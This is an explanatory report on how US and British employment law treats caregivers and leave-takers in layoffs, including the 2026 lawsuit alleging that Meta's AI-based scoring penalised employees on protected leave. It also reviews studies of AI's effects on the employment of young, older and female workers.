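If a firm of 1,000 people laid off a quarter of those who took leave and a tenth of everyone else, the disparity would be hard to prove, because sex is as poor a stand-in for taking leave as it is for caregiving.

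| | Women | Women laid off | Men | Men laid off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 40 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Took no leave | 360 | 36 | 580 | 58 |
| All | 400 | 46 (11.5%) | 600 | 63 (10.5%) |

Leave-takers were two and a half times as likely as other workers to lose their jobs, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 tries. But the gap between women and men was one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. A Title VII claim based on the firm-wide figures would probably fail, even though the formula did what the women say it did.

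Some courts have also been reluctant to treat absence rules as discrimination. Baxter Healthcare dismissed new employees who missed more than three days of a probationary period, and in 2002 the federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected a claim by a woman dismissed under this rule for absences after a miscarriage. The judges thought ruling for her would turn a ban on discrimination into a guarantee of medical leave. The 2023 pregnancy law might now help someone in her position.

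### Caring for a disabled relative

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids employers to treat a worker worse because of the worker's relationship with a disabled person. If C's child is disabled and the manager dismisses C on the assumption that C will be distracted, the dismissal is unlawful, whether C is a mother or a father. This is also the only federal discrimination rule that plainly covers people who look after a disabled parent or spouse.

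The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) lets only disabled workers themselves ask for adjustments, so it gives carers no right to different hours. If a carer misses deadlines because of hospital appointments, the ADA does not stop the firm from dismissing them for it. Motive is also hard to prove. IBM dismissed a salesman whose twin daughters had been born prematurely with serious health problems. He sued, and in 2004 the appeals court in Chicago ruled for IBM because he had no evidence that the children's condition was the reason for his dismissal.

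### Family leave and its limit

C's best claim is probably under the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 (FMLA). It gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a new child, for their own serious illness, or to care for a child, spouse or parent with a serious health condition. They must have worked for the employer for a year, including at least 1,250 hours in the past 12 months, at a site where the employer has 50 or more staff within 75 miles. In a 2018 Labor Department survey, 56% of employees qualified. The Act doesn't cover caring for a mother-in-law or for a child who has repeated ordinary colds.

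Employers may not count protected leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, including a layoff, as the law firm Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* notes. That seems to cover a low rating caused by leave. In 2012 the appeals court in Chicago ruled for a salesman who had missed work with heart trouble. It said that employers needn't lower their standards for the time a person is at work, but may have to adjust them to avoid penalising the absence itself.

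A worker on leave has no greater right to her job than if she had never taken leave. If the insurance firm closes its whole claims unit, it can dismiss a processor who is at home with a newborn along with the rest. If it cuts only some of the processors, the outcome can depend on how much an absence lowered someone's score. C scored 2 and the next lowest scored 3. If the absence lowered C's score by half a point, C would have come last anyway, but if the reduction was a point and a half, someone else would have.

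Courts differ on who must prove this. The appeals courts in Atlanta, Denver and San Francisco put the burden on the employer, while the one in Chicago leaves it with the worker. The San Francisco court is also the most favourable to workers on what they must prove. In a 2001 case, it held that an airline employee needed to prove only that her protected absences had counted against her, not that the airline meant to punish her for taking leave.

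### How carers' claims end

No one has published a count of how carers fare when they sue over layoffs. The nearest is a 2016 report by Cynthia Thomas Calvert for the Center for WorkLife Law, a research group at a San Francisco law school. It drew on more than 4,400 cases about family responsibilities of every kind, and workers won 67% of those that reached trial. Some awards were large. In 2002 a Chicago jury gave $11.65 million to a hospital maintenance worker who had lost his job while taking leave to care for his parents.

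These figures overstate carers' chances. Judges dismiss many weak claims before trial and employers settle many strong ones, so the cases that reach trial are few and unusual. A biased remark to a mother is also better evidence than a low score on a layoff list. As in age cases, an employer can defend a dismissal by citing the need to cut jobs. In 2000 the Atlanta court accepted this defence from a health insurer that had dismissed a woman in a group layoff while she was on leave.

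### States and cities that go further

Some places explicitly protect carers. The law covers parenthood in Alaska, people with children in Minnesota and New York State, and family responsibilities in Delaware and the District of Columbia. New York City has protected caregivers since 2016, including people who look after a disabled or elderly relative. The city also allows disparate-impact claims, so carers there can compare themselves with non-carers instead of relying on the diluted comparison between women and men.

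Illinois added family responsibilities to its anti-discrimination law in January 2025, but employers may still enforce evenly applied rules on attendance and productivity. A worker there could challenge a manager who distrusts parents but would have more trouble challenging a formula that applies such rules to everyone. California regulations in force since October 2025 address these formulas directly by forbidding employers to use automated decision systems that have an unjustified disparate impact by sex or disability, among other traits. Workers are now relying on the regulations in a suit against Meta.

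### Twenty-six employees against Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, as part of a shift towards AI. Employees got their notices on 20 May. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in federal court in California. The suit appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026).

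All 26 plaintiffs in the lawsuit over Meta's layoffs had taken or sought protected leave, or had asked for an adjustment for a disability. Half had taken caring or pregnancy-related leave. They were eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who had taken parental leave and one woman who had taken leave to care for a relative, according to Ortutay and Olson's *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs* (2026). Most of the others had medical absences. One scientist got her notice two days before her due date, after Meta had approved her maternity leave, according to *Meta's AI Layoff Lawsuit* (2026), published by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

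The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked staff using performance ratings, keystroke and activity data, and each person's use of AI tools, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes). They also name Metamate, an in-house AI assistant, and "second brain" agents that employees had trained. An employee on leave types nothing and uses no tokens. HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* quotes the complaint's claim that Meta "did not neutralise those inputs for protected leave". *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, by another law firm, Holland & Hart, reports one woman's claim that her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated the absence as a gap.

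The same effect can easily arise at the invented insurance firm. Suppose it ranks three processors by the number of claims they settle in a year, and the first takes three months' leave after having a baby.

| Processor | Months worked | Claims per month worked | Claims in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| Colleague 1 | 12 | 90 | 1,080 |
| Colleague 2 | 12 | 80 | 960 |

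She is the fastest of the three but ranks last by yearly total. To match the first colleague's total, she would have to settle 120 claims a month, a third more than he does. Dividing each total by months worked puts her first, and nobody needs to know why she was away. If the firm instead counted AI use over the latest three months, and she was on leave for those months, she would score zero however keen she was on the software.

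Measuring only time worked doesn't remove the whole penalty. If she also worked at half speed for a month before the birth and a month after her return, she would settle 800 claims in nine months, or about 89 a month, and fall just behind the first colleague. The Chicago ruling about the salesman suggests that family leave law wouldn't require the firm to correct for the slower months, though pregnancy law might require some adjustment.

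Meta denies all the allegations. Black (2026) reports in *Wave of the Future* that Linh Doan, a human resources director, declared to the court that "human business leaders" had made the decisions on documented, neutral criteria. Meta has also denied basing dismissals or performance reviews on AI usage.

If that last denial is true, much of the complaint fails. The statement that people made the choices matters less, because a manager who chooses by hand from a list of ratings still disadvantages people who took leave if the ratings treat leave as low output. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) describes a monitoring program that collected keystrokes and screen content from company devices, but according to the complaint, Meta used that data to build AI tools. The plaintiffs have yet to show that anyone consulted it for the decisions in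 May.

A count of 26 people also cannot show that leave-takers were at greater risk. Meta had roughly 80,000 staff. If a tenth of them had taken protected leave in the previous two years, a layoff that ignored leave would still have included about 800 of them. Showing a greater risk would require comparing the selection rate among leave-takers with everyone else's, which only Meta could do.

### What the judge decided

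The plaintiffs had signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, which they had already begun. The agreements make a narrow exception for temporary court orders, so the plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick to stop Meta from completing their dismissals on 22 July while the arbitrators considered their claims.

Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits but lacked evidence of how Meta had chosen whose jobs to cut, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* that Orrick had to accept Meta's declarations for the time being because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut them. Orrick added that arbitration would have to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible.

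He also had to decide whether the harm was irreparable, meaning that money could not make up for it later. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists the five harms the plaintiffs claimed. Orrick thought an arbitrator could remedy four of them: the loss of health insurance, leave time, unvested shares and the chance to undo the layoff. He treated the fifth, the risk to immigration status, differently. Four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country, so he ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them.

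A finding of "serious questions" requires less than showing that the plaintiffs will probably win, though their lawyers presented it as a sign that the core of the case was moving forward. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the record did not persuade him that they would probably win. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that he told them they were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order, and that their claims and their request for an independent audit of the layoffs probably belonged in arbitration.

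Arbitration is poorly suited to this kind of claim. As at IBM, each employee must proceed alone in confidential hearings, so a worker who discovered that a scoring system penalised leave could not share the evidence with other workers. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects arbitrators to settle the Meta claims in confidential agreements that create no precedent. If he is right, the most detailed allegations so far about AI and caregivers in a layoff may never be resolved publicly.

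### Britain

British law doesn't protect carers as a group either, but it still helps them more. Its version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, applies when a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Saving money alone doesn't justify the rule.

Workers also need less statistical evidence. In 2021 an appeal tribunal ruled on the case of Gemma Dobson, a community nurse dismissed because she couldn't work the flexible hours her employer wanted while caring for three children, two of them disabled. It held that tribunals must accept as established that women bear more of the burden of childcare, and sent the case back for a tribunal to decide whether the flexible-hours requirement was justified. The women in the 1,000-person firm above might do better before a British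 tribunal, since the one-point gap between the sexes would not be their only evidence.

The second advantage applies in a redundancy, the British term for a layoff. An employer may still select a woman on maternity leave, but it must offer her any suitable vacancy ahead of colleagues, including better-qualified ones. Since April 2024 this priority has run from the day she tells her employer she is pregnant until 18 months after the birth. It also covers a parent who takes at least six consecutive weeks of shared parental leave, but not a father who takes only the usual two weeks of paternity leave. An employer that automates often has a few new posts for people to check the software's work, and the priority would matter most there. It does not help if there is no suitable vacancy. Under German law, employers must consider dependants earlier, when choosing whom to dismiss.

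A British appeal tribunal has also ruled on how employers score workers on maternity leave when cutting jobs. The law firm Eversheds had to cut one of two property lawyers, and one criterion was how quickly each lawyer's work was paid for. One of them was on maternity leave and could not earn a score, so the firm gave her the maximum of 2 points. Her colleague John de Belin got 0.5 and lost his job by 27 points to 27.5. In 2011 the tribunal held that the firm had discriminated against him by doing more than was necessary to protect her. The firm could have compared their figures for a period when both were at work.

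Rights like these protect workers only if they are enforced. In a survey for the British government and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, published in 2016, about one in nine mothers said they had been dismissed, made redundant when colleagues were not, or treated so badly by their employer that they had to leave. Most of them had left because of poor treatment, and fewer than 1% of mothers had gone to a tribunal. The survey came before the 2024 extension, which might have helped some of them.

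People who care for adults have much less protection. Since 2024 a British employee has been able to take a week's unpaid leave a year to look after a dependant with a long-term need, and an employer can't lawfully dismiss her for taking it. But she has no priority for vacancies if her job is cut. If her relative is disabled, she can sue an employer that treats her worse because of the disability. The European Court of Justice established this in 2008, in a case brought by a legal secretary with a disabled son.

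## Who has lost work to AI so far?

The lawsuits against Meta and Unisys concern a few dozen people in two layoffs. No national dataset records whether someone lost a job to AI, so national statistics can't directly show whether older workers or carers have lost more jobs to it than other people. Researchers instead compare occupations with high and low AI exposure scores and look at whose employment has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anything else that hurt office work more than manual work in those years can look like an effect of AI in these comparisons.

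By this method, the clearest losses up to mid-2026 are among people in their early twenties, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The evidence on workers over 50 is mixed, and there is almost none on carers.

### Young people whom employers did not hire

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, updated in August 2026, has the most detailed figures. It uses monthly records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and counted the full-time employees of each age in each group.

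Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

The losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%. Every older age group grew, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

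The gap arose through hiring rather than separations, which have become rarer since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI. When few people leave, firms have few vacancies, which matters most to people in their early twenties who don't yet have a job.

Employment also varies with how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic publishes figures on how often people hand each occupation's tasks over to its Claude models and how often they work on them with the models. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment was about 10% lower among workers aged 22 to 25 but less than 1% lower among those over 50. Where working with the models was more common, employment of workers over 40 was about 2% higher.

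Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US Census Bureau tabulations that link workers to their employers, and groups people aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the decline came from a sudden drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment was smaller. For example, a firm that shrinks from 100 young workers to 88 can cut hiring from 30 a year to 26 and keep almost the same hiring rate without replacing the 12 lost jobs.

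*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Three AI models scored, out of 100, how much of each occupation's work AI could do before chatbots existed and how much AI agents can do now. An increase in this score that was larger by one standard deviation, about 12 points, was associated with 8% fewer workers under 30 by the first half of 2026. The estimates for people aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 were close to zero.

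Young people without a degree accounted for most of this decline. Office and administrative jobs, such as answering customers' calls, contributed 42% of it, and computer occupations only 2%.

### How much of the young workers' gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured what AI caused, and they report several results that weaken the case.

Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it shrank from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. It is unclear which estimate is better. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, the adjustment rightly removes that effect, but it also removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at the kind of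 work people learn at college.

The most and least exposed occupations were also on different paths before ChatGPT. Office work held up better than most jobs during the lockdowns, and by mid-2020 the most exposed occupations had gained 13 points on the least exposed among workers who were young. That gain was gone by November 2022, and the most exposed occupations have since fallen a further 17 points. A return to normal after the pandemic could explain the first fall but not the second.

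The gap is also larger in payroll records than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial firms. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The ADP sample also includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it would miss young people who found work at small new companies.

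Timing may explain some of the difference. Dominski and colleagues found a national decline among workers under 30 of 3% to 5% in comparisons ending in 2025 and about 8% in those ending in 2026. A survey that ended in 2024 would have missed most of that decline.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the revision, also cautions that the estimates allowing for each firm's overall changes in hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method after the researchers improved their data processing.

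Other explanations account for part of the decline, but apparently not all of it. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to unexpected changes in interest rates. Dominski and colleagues found that adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home reduced their estimate by up to half, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change from a similar adjustment.

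*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares possible causes of young people's poor job prospects, including weaker overall demand for labour and rising demand for AI jobs. The drop in job openings mattered most and AI-related demand was secondary, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*. But employers' demand for AI jobs is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, so the comparison is a weak test of whether AI replaced anyone.

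The Brookings review, which predates the August revision, called claims of harm to particular groups premature. It noted that the US mix of occupations had changed over the previous three years about as fast as it did after office computers and the internet arrived. Dominski and colleagues also cite studies of Nordic government records that found little effect on young workers. The case that AI has reduced entry-level hiring has strengthened since the Brookings review, but the 19% figure is better read as the size of a gap than as the number of jobs AI has taken.

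### Workers over 50 in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no comparable gap for experienced workers. The table shows how many percentage points faster or slower employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Age | Gap | Range | Gap among occupations with similar shares of graduates | Range |
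|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| 26 to 30 | −4.8 | −11 to +2 | −4.5 | −14 to +5 |
| 31 to 34 | −1.4 | −7 to +4 | −1.5 | −11 to +8 |
| 35 to 40 | +0.1 | −6 to +6 | +1.3 | −8 to +11 |
| 41 to 49 | +3.1 | −3 to +9 | 0.0 | −8 to +8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −7 to +5 | −2.9 | −10 to +4 |

The estimate for people over 50 is close to zero, but the true effect could be a loss of several percent. The researchers published twelve versions of the estimate, using two samples of firms and six sets of controls. All twelve are negative, ranging from −0.9 to −4.7 points, and chance could explain any of them. They aren't twelve separate pieces of evidence, because they draw on much the same data. In the version with the largest loss for the over-50s, the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 is almost the same, at −5.1 points. The contrast between young and old is strong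 in the raw figures but much weaker once the researchers allow for education, interest rates and remote work.

Older workers who kept their jobs may have lost some pay growth. Among people who stayed with the same employer, average base pay after inflation grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, and this wasn't limited to young workers. But the differences were small, and the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations.

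### More people over 55 leaving work

The main evidence that AI may be shortening older people's careers comes from a brief by Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026). Sanzenbacher followed workers aged 55 and over in the Current Population Survey, which interviews people for four months, then for another four after an eight-month break. This let him check whether people who had a job at the fourth interview still had one a year later.

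Each worker's occupation had an exposure score from 0 to 100, averaging 54, with a standard deviation of 18. Sanzenbacher estimated how, before ChatGPT's release, the score related to the chance of leaving work, and how that relationship changed afterwards, allowing for differences in education, pay and other characteristics. The first interviews ran from January 2014 to April 2025, and Sanzenbacher left out people whose second interview fell in the worst of the pandemic.

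Before ChatGPT's release, older people in jobs more exposed to AI tended to have longer careers. Those whose jobs scored one standard deviation higher on exposure were 0.55 percentage points less likely to be out of work a year later. After the release, that gap shrank by 0.50 points, removing nearly all of the advantage.

The table shows the implied chance that a typical older worker in each of six occupations would be out of work a year later.

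| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

The predicted increase for programmers is more than a quarter, though they would still be less likely than painters to stop working. These predictions use the average relationship across all occupations, so programmers' actual exits could have risen by more or less.

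About half of the extra exits, 0.28 points, were into unemployment, meaning people had no job and were looking for one. The estimate for people who had stopped looking was the same size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The share who described themselves as retired hardly changed. The brief is better evidence that older people lost jobs and looked for new ones than that they chose to retire rather than learn to use AI, although Sanzenbacher later titled a column on the results *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*.

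The result depends on comparing two periods that differed in other ways. Most of the earlier period came before the pandemic, and the later one includes the contraction of the technology industry and higher interest rates. Sanzenbacher also mentions cuts to government research spending, which may have fallen heavily on jobs exposed to AI. But rapid hiring by AI start-ups may be hiding some losses.

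The brief also has no younger comparison group. It shows that older people in jobs exposed to AI left work more often than their counterparts did in earlier years, but it doesn't show whether they fared worse than 40-year-olds in the same jobs.

### Why more exits need not mean fewer older workers

The payroll study and the Boston College brief appear to conflict, but both could be right. The payroll study compares exposed with less exposed occupations from November 2022 onwards. If older workers in exposed jobs used to stay longer than everyone else and now leave at about the same rate, their numbers will also grow at about the same rate. A comparison starting in November 2022 would then show no gap, even though these workers had lost an advantage.

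The two studies also measure different outcomes. Separations in the payroll records include moves to another employer, whereas Sanzenbacher counts only people with no job a year later. Suppose that in a normal year 20 of every 100 older workers leave their employer, and 10 of them have no job a year later. If workers become more cautious about changing jobs, perhaps only 16 leave, of whom 5 move to another employer and 11 have no job a year later. Separations would fall by 20%, but the number left without a job would rise by 10%.

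The payroll sample misses some of the people most at risk, because it follows only firms that existed throughout the period and the main figures cover only full-time staff. A household survey includes part-time workers and people whose employer closed. The payroll study's oldest group also starts at 50, so growth among people aged 50 to 54 could offset losses among those 55 and older.

Even if the extra exits showed up fully in the number of older workers, the payroll study might not detect them. Suppose the typical worker in the most exposed fifth scores 50 points, or about 2.8 standard deviations, higher on Sanzenbacher's scale than the typical worker in the least exposed fifth. An extra 0.50 points of exit a year for each standard deviation would come to about 1.4 points a year, or 5 points between November 2022 and June 2026. The range in the payroll table includes a loss of that size,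 since it goes down to a loss of 7 points.

Dominski and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest effect on older workers. They used the same household survey as Sanzenbacher, but measured the change in each occupation over three years. The number of workers aged 50 to 64 fell by 0.8% for each standard deviation of exposure, and their unemployment rate rose by 0.2 percentage points. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the 0.3-point rise in unemployment among people aged 30 to 49 is, so the older group doesn't stand out.

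Unemployment rose most clearly among graduates, by 0.55 points for each standard deviation, and the rise was about half a point in every age group. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations also grew, so employers seem to have been hiring some experienced graduates while others were losing their jobs. An older graduate who needs longer to find work would suffer more from that turnover.

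### Layoffs and unemployment claims

California's unemployment insurance records give a more direct view of layoffs. Applicants choose their previous occupation from a list, which let Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues match each claim to an exposure score in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026). They found no statewide surge up to May 2026. Workers from the most exposed occupations made 27.8% of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3% in 2023 to 2025, a difference that could be due to chance.

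Claims did rise among some groups. People with a bachelor's degree who had worked in the most exposed occupations filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high in professional services.

The July 2023 peak was probably due in large part to technology firms laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic, since few employers were using generative AI widely by then. Hyman and colleagues think this explains less well why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026, but they don't say with any certainty that AI is the cause.

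To check that the records could pick up layoffs linked to AI, the study examined six large employers that had announced such cuts. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially from exposed occupations, and about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

In a technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues divide the exposed claims into four age groups, from 25 to 35 up to 56 to 65. Claims rose by similar proportions in all four, with no clear divergence since 2022. This is the best available evidence on whether layoffs in exposed occupations have hit older workers harder, and it suggests that they haven't. But the records undercount both the youngest and oldest workers. Some young people haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and a 62-year-old who takes a severance package and retires may never apply. The figures also don't account for the number of workers in each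 age group, so similar increases in claims don't necessarily mean similar risks.

In its latest survey of displaced workers, which covers job losses of every kind, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, or nearly 30%. However, the previous survey covered 2021 to 2023, when employers were hiring quickly after the pandemic, so some increase was likely even without AI.

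The three-year rule excludes most people in their early twenties and more than half of all workers displaced in the period, so the survey is most informative about established workers. The clearest age difference is in finding new work. People aged 55 to 64 were much less likely than those aged 25 to 54 to have done so by January 2026.

### Women and men

At every age, women's occupations are more exposed to AI than men's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found steeper employment declines among young women than among young men. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported figures from the same project showing that 65% of women aged 22 to 25 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 51% of men.

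Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in similarly exposed jobs. The table shows the average yearly change since late 2022.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth of occupations | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −4.5% | −2.5% |

Women's growth trails men's by 1.4 points a year in the least exposed jobs and by 2.0 points in the most exposed. If AI were the main cause, the gap should be much wider in the most exposed jobs. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the mix of occupations women work in.

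A rough calculation suggests that this can't just mean that more women work in highly exposed groups. The two most exposed groups did about 21 points worse than the rest over the whole period, and women were about 14 points more likely to work in them, which would slow women's growth by about 3 points. But women fell behind men by 5 to 7 points over the same period in both the most and least exposed groups. The researchers' explanation is more convincing if it includes the different jobs men and women do within each group. In the most exposed fifth, for example, a larger share of men than women work in technical jobs such as software development. All jobs in that fifth count as equally exposed, but employers may not have cut hiring equally in all of them.

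These figures cover only women in their early twenties, relatively few of whom have children or care for a parent. The evidence on older women is more limited. In California, claims from exposed occupations rose by similar proportions for women and men, and have since fallen slightly more for women.

Displaced women were less likely than displaced men to have left the labour force by January 2026 (14.3% compared with 17.0%), according to the federal survey results in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). But a mother who moved from full-time to part-time work would count as having found a job, even if her income had halved.

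### Parents and carers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to separately estimate AI's effect on the jobs of parents or of people who care for adults. ADP's payroll study reports results by age and sex. The California figures cover age, sex, race, education, industry and region, but not children or other dependants. Sanzenbacher controlled for some family characteristics but reported no separate results for caregiving workers.

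People aged 35 to 49 are the most likely to have children at home, and the payroll study found no sign that this age group had lost jobs in exposed occupations. This is only limited evidence that parents have kept their jobs. If mothers with children at home made up a quarter of exposed workers aged 35 to 40, and 10% of them lost their jobs while nobody else did, employment in the age group would fall by 2.5%, well within the margin of about 6 points either way in the table. The fall would be smaller still if employers replaced some of those mothers with people of the same age.

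The most relevant indirect evidence concerns part-time work. Dominski and colleagues found that over three years, the share of people working part-time fell by 0.74 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure, while it rose by 0.67 points across all occupations. The fall was 1.05 points among workers aged 30 to 49 and 0.80 points among those aged 50 to 64. Average weekly hours rose by about 12 minutes.

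This could help carers if people who wanted longer hours were getting them, or hurt them if employers were cutting part-time jobs that parents depended on. The figures don't show which happened because they don't track whether part-timers moved to full-time work or left. Either way, with fewer part-time jobs in these occupations, workers would have less to fall back on after a layoff. In Germany, many mothers who lost full-time jobs later took part-time ones. An American mother who lost an office job and wanted shorter hours might have to look in a different occupation, where her experience would probably be worth less.

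Researchers could use Sanzenbacher's method to compare parents with other workers before and after ChatGPT's release, because the Current Population Survey already records whether people live with their own children. The sample would include few mothers of very young children, the group that lost most after layoffs in Germany. Making a similar comparison for people who look after elderly or disabled relatives would require a large survey that regularly asks about both jobs and care.

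## What do past waves predict about AI job loss?

Employment data up to mid-2026 show a hiring slump for young workers, uncertain losses for older workers and almost nothing about carers. To say more about the coming years, researchers look at who holds the jobs exposed to AI, how well those people could cope with losing them, and what happened when earlier machines arrived. The comparison with earlier machines is the least reliable, because AI differs from a telephone exchange or a welding robot in ways that could change who loses out.

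### Who could manage a job change

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored the adaptive capacity of workers in 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce. They used four measures for each occupation:

- Savings: the typical worker's liquid wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles.
- Skills: how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
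- Density: how many jobs there are per square mile in the places where the occupation's workers are found.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They expressed each measure as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and calculated

(savings + skills + density − age) ÷ 4.

They then ranked the results from 0 to 100, so a score of 22 means the average worker in that occupation is better placed than 22% of US workers.

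Higher savings can offset an older workforce in this formula. If an occupation's share of workers over 55 is one standard deviation above average and everything else is typical, it scores −0.25. If its workers' savings are also one standard deviation above average, its score returns to zero. Manning and Aguirre justify the age penalty with studies in which older workers who lost their jobs were less likely than younger ones to retrain, move or change occupation, and lost more than twice as much in earnings. They also cite a study in which the youngest and oldest both lost more than people in between.

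About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, mainly because exposed workers tend to have more savings. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter of occupations for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women, according to Manning and colleagues.

| Highly exposed occupation | Workers | Adaptive capacity |
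|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.5 million | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 24 |
| Receptionists | 965,000 | 30 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 229,000 | 30 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 99 |

The 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations, and more than two thirds are office clerks or general secretaries. The total depends heavily on the cut-off score of 25. Receptionists and claims clerks, whose work the invented insurance firm automated, fall just outside it. Raising the cut-off to include scores of 30 would add about 1.3 million workers.

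A chapter with the same title in a 2026 book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, counts 3.3 million highly exposed, low-capacity workers instead of 6.1 million. In the chapter, Manning and Aguirre cover only 300 occupations and count 34.7 million highly exposed workers in total. The smaller sample can't explain the whole difference, because the highly exposed group is only 2.4 million smaller, while its low-capacity part is 2.8 million smaller. At least one large occupation has probably crossed the low-capacity cut-off, and office clerks alone could account for most of the gap. The 6.1 million figure, from the working paper dated 9 January 2026, is better to use because it covers more of the workforce and has a published list of occupations.

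The scores describe how well people might cope with a layoff, not how likely they are to have one. Each score covers a whole occupation, so a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small company gets the same high score as a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, objects that the scores leave out housing, which is the main savings of many households. Including it would probably raise the scores of occupations with many older homeowners.

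A high score doesn't guarantee a small loss either. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which graduates' wages fell by 20% after displacement, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school, and another in which more education was associated with smaller losses. A financial analyst may lose a larger share of her pay than an office clerk and still find it easier to pay the rent.

None of the four measures accounts for caregiving. A secretary who has to pick up her children at three o'clock can't take many of the jobs that the density measure counts.

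### Exposure by sex and age

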